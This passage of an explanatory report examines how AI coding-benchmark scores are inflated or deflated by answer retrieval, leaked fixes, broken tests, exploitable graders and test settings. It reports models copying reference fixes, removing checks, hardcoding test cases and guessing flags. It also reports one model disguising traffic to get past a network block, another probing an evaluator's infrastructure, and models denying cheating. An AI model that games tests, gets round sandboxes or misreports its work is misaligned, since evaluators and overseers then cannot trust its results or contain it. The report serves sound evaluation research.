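Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern while repairing the benchmark. A leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Because only about a third of these successes had depended on copying, the share of copied answers is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. The drop in score on a clean test is a better guide.

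The gap Cursor found is also specific to its own test runs. Anthropic, using a different setup, reported a launch score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which is lower than even Cursor's sealed result. Jain notes that the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to retrieve answers. Some of Cursor's copies of the test environments also predated a fix in which SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits.

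Some launch scores change little when models are retested in sealed environments. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports tests with project history removed and GitHub blocked. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% with OpenAI's harness, compared with a reported 57.7%. Neither result suggests that leaked answers added many points to the original score.

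### How retrieval changes the apparent gain

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Its results for several models show how retrieval affects gains as well as scores.

| Model and effort setting | Ordinary score | Sealed score | Clean-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 points |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 points |
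| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 points |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.80 points |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 points |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the gains were:

ordinary gain = 91.16 − 76.33 = 14.83 points

sealed gain = 82.03 − 76.06 = 5.97 points

The difference is 8.86 points, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappears in the sealed environment. Opus 4.6 had almost no gap, so nearly all of Opus 4.8's 9.13-point gap appeared as progress.

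The 60% is an estimate for one pair of models at one setting. At high effort, a setting below maximum, the ordinary gain was 6.98 points and the sealed gain was 4.04, so about 42% of the gain disappeared. With only 300 tasks, the sealed gain of 5.97 points has a standard error of up to about 3.3 points, so the size of the remaining improvement is uncertain.

The GPT models show no such growth. GPT-5.5's gap at its xhigh setting was slightly smaller than GPT-5.4's, so retrieval barely affected the comparison between them. Retrieval did affect comparisons between companies. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the ordinary test but trailed it by 4.5 in the sealed one.

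Other teams have measured larger gaps for the older models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) removed later commits from SWE-bench Pro and found that scores fell by 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Cursor had found a gap of less than a point for Opus 4.6 on this benchmark, even though it also restricted web access. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) measured a drop of 8.0 points for Opus 4.7 on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. That is nearly twice Cursor's figure at maximum effort.

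How much a gain is inflated depends as much on the older model's gap as on the newer one's. If Opus 4.6 really had a 7-point gap on SWE-bench Pro, only about half of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point gap there would count as false progress. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different harnesses.

The gap can also shrink from one model to the next. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs (5%). Cursor's auditor found that the older Opus 4.8 had taken a fix from the web in 57% of its runs. The tests differed in many ways, but if a new model does retrieve fewer answers than its predecessor, an ordinary comparison of their scores will understate its progress.

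### Whether sealing removes legitimate help

Programmers routinely consult documentation and related projects. A sealed test environment blocks access to these as well as to the answers, so part of the drop in scores may come from preventing ordinary research rather than copying.

An experiment at the chip company Nvidia offers a rough check. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with and without internet access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking the internet lowered their scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points. On DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tasks instead of reusing published fixes, it lowered them by 1.5 to 4.4 points. If the scores fell mainly because the models lost legitimate help, the two drops should have been more similar.

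DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so drops of that size could be due to chance. The models could also find some useful material online for its new tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that published answers account for most of the loss on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### How often models look for answers

In 2025, CAISI searched its past test records and found few cases where a model succeeded by finding the answer. On Cybench's 40 tasks, GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge three times, and OpenAI's earlier o3 did so once. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, only o3 succeeded by reading a newer version of the code, and it did so on two tasks. Claude Opus 4 viewed some later commits, but none contained the fix for the bug it was working on.

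CAISI also looked for models that satisfied the grader without finding an existing answer. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks or writing code for the particular test cases. On CVE-Bench, where models must exploit known security flaws, several models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to disable a server through a specific bug but overloaded it instead.

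Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge has been solved, and some did so in most of their attempts. None guessed correctly. CAISI had people check the successful cases it reported, but warns that its search may have missed others.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, counted attempts to recover a fix from project history. Shi (2026) reports in *DeepSWE* rates of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7 and about 1% for Gemini models. Datacurve saw no attempts by GPT models. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.3 points GPT-5.4 lost when Gupta and colleagues removed later commits, unless Datacurve missed some attempts or part of the drop was due to chance. Shi's figures cover only project history, while most of the retrieval in Cursor's study used the web.

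In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. The institute used a monitoring model to search records of its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models, and GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat at a rate of 14.1%.

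A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI's rate includes attacks on systems outside the task, which Datacurve did not count. Datacurve's rate includes attempts that recovered nothing, while Cursor's 63% counts only successful runs. The figures therefore can't be used to rank models by honesty, and they don't directly measure score inflation. AISI reviews the records behind its published capability results by hand and is not aware of any undetected cheating that has raised them.

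Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack benchmarks far more than older ones. The Opus results fit that claim, but the GPT results do not. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating, and the rate Datacurve measured fell from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. How a developer trains its models probably matters more than capability alone.

### A trained habit or unclear rules

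Gui argues that answer retrieval is a "learned shortcut". In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results such as passing tests, which reinforces the behaviour that produced them. If the training tasks leak their answers, searching for leaks earns rewards, and the model may keep searching in environments that leak nothing. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also raises the possibility that models learn such strategies in training.

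In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside describe a related problem during a training run. Their model Laguna M.1 jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been finding solutions in project histories. After the team removed them, agents searched GitHub and, when that was blocked, web archives and package sites.

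The timing supports Gui's explanation, but Adams and colleagues also argue that an agent that seems determined to cheat may lack clear enough instructions and training about which methods are off limits. Reading a project's history is a normal part of engineering, and a human programmer might well copy an earlier fix found there. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security bug that the task called a regression, meaning that something which once worked had broken again. The agent searched the history for the original fix and copied its pattern almost line by line.

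Gui tested nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects to see whether they would search for answers that weren't there. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later commits. Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after working on the problem and getting stuck. Two small jobs, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, prompted no searches. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copied project. It searched the history, the network and the rest of the machine before settling on its own plan.

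This is good evidence that the models look for answers, but it does not show where they learned to do so. Checking is the only way to find out whether an environment is sealed, so a resourceful model would search it if no rule forbade that.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the effect of such a rule. Their ordinary instructions neither allowed nor banned looking up solutions. A second version told the model to build its own solution from the supplied code and not to use the project's later versions, later commits or remembered fixes. Three judge models read each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut. The results for SWE-bench Multilingual with internet access were:

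| Model | Attempts, ordinary instructions | Attempts, explicit rule | Score, ordinary instructions | Score, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 14.2% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 9.8% | 87.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 13.8% | 89.6% | 76.9% |

A clear rule against looking up answers cut attempts from most runs to a few, and scores fell to within about two points of what the models achieved under ordinary instructions without the internet. Unclear rules therefore explain much of this behaviour in these models. The few remaining attempts are harder to interpret, because people and the judge models disagreed on 11% to 23% of runs under the explicit rule, about as often as the judges flagged an attempt.

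Clear rules don't always prevent cheating. Poolside's instruction against copying solutions reduced copying in a model especially prone to it but did not eliminate it. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding. In other cases, models described a prohibited action as allowed, and AISI accepts that they may have genuinely misunderstood.

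The two explanations are compatible, because training can make a model more likely to search for answers, and the rules and tools in a particular test can determine whether it does. Opus 4.8's results show how much the setting matters. In Gui's test, it made no attempt to search for the answer on 19 tasks, and on the twentieth it inspected installed software, which the task reasonably required. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But in Cursor's study, where Opus 4.8 had open internet access and different instructions, it retrieved most of its successful answers.

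### What sealed environments and transcript audits catch

Sealing works best when the test software, rather than the model, enforces it. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the server that runs the model. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that server, and the system refused it. Some agents that could not download a package made a fake one in the test environment, so Dan and colleagues copy the agent's code changes into a fresh environment before grading, which leaves such fakes behind. A fake hidden in the code changes could still get through.

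Agents can still find answers when a test environment is only partly sealed. Cursor let agents reach package sites so that they could install the software they needed, but a newer release of a package may contain the fix. CAISI had already seen o3 use package tools to find newer code. Jain calls the restriction a "best-effort control", and Cursor's scores from the sealed tests may still include some retrieved answers.

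A benchmark score can be contaminated even when the test blocks internet access, because the block can't remove what a model remembers from training. Ludwig and colleagues blocked the internet and cleaned the project histories, yet under ordinary instructions their judges still found that 15% to 26% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual solved the task with help from a shortcut. The agents fell back on files in the environment and code they remembered.

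Strict sealing can also make a score too low. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a test policy that bans web access, even though some task descriptions link to pages or images the agent might need. The policy also bans common ways of reading project history, and for some agents it marks a successful run as failed if the record shows they were used. Such an agent would lose credit for a correct solution even if it only checked why someone wrote a line of code years earlier. Ludwig and colleagues let agents read commits made before the bug was fixed, which takes away less of the legitimate help.

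Some tests require internet access. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a video, and Adams and colleagues found GPT-5.4 searching for the solution on a site about completing video games quickly. In another task, an agent found a program online that solved a similar graphics problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues hesitate to call this second case cheating, because recognising that someone has solved a similar problem is an important engineering skill.

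Where sealing is impractical, testers can audit the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run. CAISI recommends using AI tools for this because spot checks can miss rare behaviour. Adams and colleagues had good early results using models as judges, but point out that a judge detects only the kinds of cheating its designers already know about, so they still review samples by hand.

Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning at all, because it decides how much to write before each action.

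Anthropic used a transcript audit to correct its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In March 2026, a month after publishing the system card, it ran an improved detection system on the results. In the multi-agent version of the test, the new system flagged 11 unintended solutions that the original had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

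## Broken test questions and faulty grading

Sealing the test environment stops an agent from looking up the answer, but the score still depends on fair tasks and a correct grader. A grader that rejects correct work makes the score too low, and one that accepts incomplete work makes it too high.

### How hidden tests grade code

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the original code and passes once someone has fixed the bug. The second passes before and after the fix, and shows whether the agent's change broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

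These tests come from the human change that originally fixed the bug. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that programmers wrote most of them to confirm that one fix worked, not to accept every working fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the type hints in a program. The original programmer added a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

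Tests can also cover features that the task description leaves out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three reported bugs in one function, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Other tests check too little. Dan and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task to build a new cache, which stores results for later use. The tests cover only what happens when an operation fails, so a cache that never stores or retrieves anything would pass.

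### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the final 500 from the rest. The screening missed some lenient tests, and a year later 26 of the 500 tasks could still be passed with an incorrect solution.

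In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

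The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose from those o3 often failed. Unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where overly lenient tests are most likely to go unnoticed.

OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents that could access the code and run tests then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before consulting the automated analysis.

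The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had given the benchmark five months earlier.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Across the kinds of flaw that the agents identified, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter selected, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

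Aggarwal and Hu later found overly strict tests without starting from tasks that models had failed. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether the tests would accept every reasonable correct fix. On 206 tasks with known labels, the two models together caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

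To see whether strict tests were rejecting correct solutions, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best public submissions. The loosened tests accepted 61% of them, enough to raise a submission's score by up to 12 points. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, because 29% of failed solutions also passed when the researchers forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged.

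### Datacurve's audit and the disputes over DeepSWE

VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had checked SWE-bench Pro's grader on 30 randomly chosen tasks. The company ran ten model configurations three times on each task, then used a language model to judge whether each attempt had solved the problem. The model's verdict differed from the grader's on 32% of attempts. If the model's verdicts were right, the grader rejected correct work in 24% of attempts and accepted wrong work in 8.5%, lowering the average score by about 15 points.

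No human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts, and with only 30 tasks, one bad task could account for 3 points. Datacurve also had an interest in the result because it was launching its own benchmark, DeepSWE. By the same method, DeepSWE's grader wrongly rejected 1.1% of attempts and wrongly accepted 0.3%.

Others have found more faults in DeepSWE. Anthropic has complained that some hidden tests accept only one solution. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its own grader. All failed at first because Kim's machine lacked required software, and four still failed after it was installed. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some software had changed since Datacurve built the environments.

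Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed problems with changed software packages and removed unreliable tests. Most scores changed by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's score at medium effort rose from 28% to 37%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged DeepSWE's grader much more harshly in *TestJack*. Their audit starts with a solution that has passed the benchmark's tests. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the solution may violate and writes new tests for them. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the audited solution fails it. A second agent then checks that the description requires the tested behaviour.

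| Benchmark | Passing solutions that failed a new test | Score before audit | Score after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, or about 20% of all attempts, while Datacurve's figure was 0.3% of all attempts. The gap is far too large to be chance, and much of it probably comes from how strict the two audits were. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an agent added a way to replace selected items in a list. Its code passed the official tests but failed when the replacement items came from the same list. Reviewers might disagree about whether the agent failed the task or built a working feature with a bug.

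Yao and colleagues have solid evidence that many passing solutions contain such bugs, because anyone can rerun their tests. But they audited only solutions that had passed, so their corrections can't raise a score. On SWE-bench Verified, they subtracted about 6 points for wrongly accepted solutions, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add as many as 12 points for wrongly rejected ones. The studies used different models' solutions, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a true score.

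### A ceiling on the score

If no model can pass a broken task, such tasks put a ceiling on the score. OpenAI did not publish a ceiling, but its counts imply one. On SWE-bench Verified, 59.4% of 138 is 82 flawed tasks, so

ceiling = (500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%.

On SWE-bench Pro, tasks with overly lenient tests don't lower the ceiling, because a model can still pass them. Excluding them from the flawed tasks leaves 27.4 − 4.1 = 23.3% of all tasks by the agent review's count and 34.1 − 9.4 = 24.7% by the engineers' count, so the ceiling is 76.7% or 75.3%.

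When OpenAI published its first audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and progress had slowed, as one would expect near a ceiling of 83.6%. But by June 2026, launch scores were well above it. R&D World (2026) collected Anthropic's results from its system cards:

| Model | Launch score on SWE-bench Verified | Approximate tasks passed, of 500 | Fewest of the 82 flawed tasks it could have passed |
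|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 470 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 478 | 60 |

The last column assumes that the model passed all 418 other tasks, so the true numbers are probably higher. Scores on SWE-bench Pro also exceeded the ceiling. Mythos 5's 80.3% is about 587 tasks, which must include at least 26 flagged as broken in the agent review, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

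A model can pass an unfair task without cheating, because the unstated requirement may be easy to guess. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that people had rated fair and nearly all the top submissions had passed. The tests required choices that the descriptions left open, but most agents happened to make those choices. Overly strict tests still lower a model's chances of success. Across all flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions succeeded 31% of the time on average, compared with 88% on the other tasks.

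A model may also have memorized the missing detail, as GPT-5.2 had with Django's "edit_only" parameter, or may find it during the test. In Cursor's study, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro score from above the ceiling to below it.

Finally, the auditors may have mistaken hard tasks for impossible ones. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes only 113 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, because it requires an audit to have published specific evidence against each one. If those were the only impossible tasks, the ceiling would be 84.5%, which is above Mythos 5's score. A score above an estimated ceiling is a good reason to read the model's transcripts on the flawed tasks, but the score alone doesn't show how the model passed them.

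Broken tasks affect gains as well as scores. If b is the share of broken tasks, q a model's success rate on sound tasks and g its success rate on broken ones, then

score = (1 − b)q + bg

gain = (1 − b)(q₂ − q₁) + b(g₂ − g₁).

If neither model can pass the broken tasks, the benchmark understates progress. With a quarter of the tasks broken, a 12-point improvement on sound tasks appears as a gain of 9 points. If the newer model passes more broken tasks because it remembers or retrieves more of the unstated details, part of the measured gain does not come from better programming. Fable 5 scored 6.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, but the published scores do not show how much of that gain came from broken tasks.

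### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Some solutions produce what the grader checks instead of what the task asks for. In one DeepSWE run that Yao and colleagues examined, the official tests checked the length of some compressed data but did not decompress it. The agent cut off the end of the data to make it short enough, and its solution passed even though the data was no longer a valid compressed file.

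That trick exploited a gap in one task's tests, but other weaknesses affect a whole benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. Across ten popular agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing and computer use, BenchJack reported 219 flaws. It obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

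The most common serious weakness was poor separation between the agent and the grader. If the agent can change the grader's environment, or if the agent's code can alter results that the grader relies on, one exploit may work on almost every task. Other benchmarks left answers where the agent could read them or had graders that accepted loose text matches.

BenchJack was instructed to find exploits, so its near-perfect scores show how far these graders could be exploited. They do not show how models behave in an ordinary test, or that any developer's launch score depended on an exploit. Still, a developer that finds a suspiciously high score has reason to check for exploits before publishing it.

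Some graders were much easier to fix than others. Wang and colleagues alternated between fixing flaws and rerunning BenchJack on four benchmarks with sounder designs, including SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and it fell to zero on the web-browsing test WebArena and the computer-use test OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, one round of fixes blocked the original exploit, but BenchJack found new ways to exploit most tasks.

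### Two repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, worked with the AI company Reflection AI to repair it. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues revised 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Of the revised tasks, 228 had faults in the grading software or test environment. Some graders ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant, which could cause crashes or timeouts.

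The instructions for another 119 tasks left out a requirement. In one, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Dan and colleagues added the missing rule and did not change the test. For each repair made during the main engineering review, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution tried to solve the task from the new instructions. The repair was kept only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

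On V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. At launch, Fable 5.1 had scored 81.2% on the original benchmark, passing about 594 of 731 tasks. On V2 it passed about 636 of 642. Even if it originally failed all 89 discarded tasks, it passed at least 42 tasks on V2 that it had failed before. Its settings also differed between the two tests, so the repairs may not explain all of these changes.

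The V2 scores were high even though Dan and colleagues had also blocked the web and removed later commits, which should lower scores. This suggests that unfair tasks and faulty grading had considerably lowered the strongest models' scores on the original test. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no model configuration had previously solved. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

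V2 does less to fix tests that check too little. Engineers discarded 33 such tasks and repaired one, but did not write new tests for the rest of the benchmark. Since Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of the passing solutions they examined on the original SWE-bench Pro, some solutions that pass V2 are probably incomplete too. V2 also leaves little room to measure further progress, because Opus 5 failed only four tasks. Scores on a separate set of 51 harder tasks vary more, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but do not separate the top four models.

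SWE-Bench Pro Verified, an independent repair of SWE-Bench Pro, started with 119 tasks that had publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, 75 of those revisions addressed overly strict tests. The project also blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files. Dan and colleagues report that, with leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The net loss of 171 passes is about 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731 tasks.

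This drop measures the effect of blocking leaks, while the V2 scores also reflect hundreds of repairs that made tasks fairer. SWE-Bench Pro Verified probably still has many unfair tasks. It repaired 75 tasks for strict tests, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 of the other 656.

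## How test settings change a model's score

Even when a benchmark has sound tasks and a fair grader, one model's score can vary widely depending on the prompt, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the tools, what the model can remember between steps, and when the run is stopped. The tester chooses these settings, and few of them have one right answer. The choices mislead most when a table compares models tested under different settings.

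### Prompts and reasoning effort

Prompts for question-and-answer benchmarks often begin with a few worked examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give. A "five-shot" prompt contains five. Coding agents usually get general instructions instead, and these can also affect the score. In a footnote to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model took the coding test FrontierCode 1.1 with a message asking it to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI adapted the message from its Codex product and says it did not optimise it for the test. The footnote mentions only Astra, so the message may account for some of Astra's 5.8-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the main set of tasks.

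Reasoning effort is hard to compare between companies because each developer defines its own levels, so "high" on one company's model can mean far more computation than "high" on another's. Cost is a better common measure. In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the first of its ARC-AGI reasoning tests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The higher score shows what the system could do at almost any price, but the lower one is more useful to someone paying for each answer.

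### One attempt, five attempts and a vote

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and each attempt is independent and has a 60% chance of being right. If the model answers each question once, it scores 60%.

The tester could instead let it answer five times and take the more common answer. The vote is right when at least three of the five attempts are right:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

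That gives a score of 68%. At pass@5, where one right answer in five attempts is enough, the model fails a question only by being wrong five times in a row:

1 − (0.4)⁵ = 0.990.

The score is now 99%, and the model is no better than it was at 60%.

A user who asks once and can't check the answer should expect it to be right 60% of the time. The same user can get 68% by asking five times and taking the majority answer, at about five times the cost. Only a user who can recognise the right answer among the five can get the 99%. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can sometimes do that. On a two-option question, however, five attempts will usually include both options without showing the user which is right, and five coin tosses would include the right answer nearly as often.

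Voting helps only on questions where the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. If the model has a 40% chance of answering each two-option question correctly, a vote of five lowers the score to 32%.

Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four. Its actual score was much lower, evidently because it tends to get the same result each time it tries a given task. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its lead over Sol is about the same on both measures, at 32 points for one attempt and 30.5 for four. The launch table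 uses the single-attempt scores for both models.

### Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 using different test settings for each model. It reported scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Gemini Ultra produced 32 reasoned answers to each question. Google used the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and the model's single most probable answer if they didn't. GPT-4 gave one answer to each question after seeing five worked examples.

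Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both methods:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers with voting | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points when the models gave one answer per question, and Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points with voting. The headline comparison used Gemini Ultra's score with voting and GPT-4's score without it. Google labelled the methods in small type, and Gemini's lead with voting was a fair result. But a reader who wanted one answer per question and relied on the headline would have picked the lower-scoring model.

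In February 2025, OpenAI employees objected to a chart xAI had published of scores on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The chart showed Grok 3 at 93%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Grok 3's score came from a vote among 64 attempts. The chart marked which part of that score came from voting, but it unfairly favored Grok 3 by leaving out a 64-attempt score for o3-mini. With one attempt each, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

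### Tools, time and turns

Tools change what a test measures. With a code interpreter, for example, a model can write a program to search for an answer instead of reasoning it out. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites a result from SWE-agent, an early coding harness. Replacing a plain command line with commands designed for a language model raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points.

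ARC Prize turns tools off by default and says it will disclose any exceptions. It rules out web search because a search could leak its unpublished tasks. In a separate experiment, it let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing the puzzle games in its newest test. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who played the same games had no code interpreter.

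A limit on time or steps penalises slow models, and it can distort the measured gain between two models if only one of them reaches it. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on ExploitBench (June–August 2026), a set of 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol kept hitting the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% in similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The gain is 33.5 points using Sol's lower score and 27.5 using the higher one. Neither is clearly right, because TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 11.5% used an effort level that customers can't buy for Sol.

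For another security test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own two models. It says the models are fast enough that removing the limit made little difference.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest documented effect of test settings in a recent launch concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed in tests with about 500 members of the public. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

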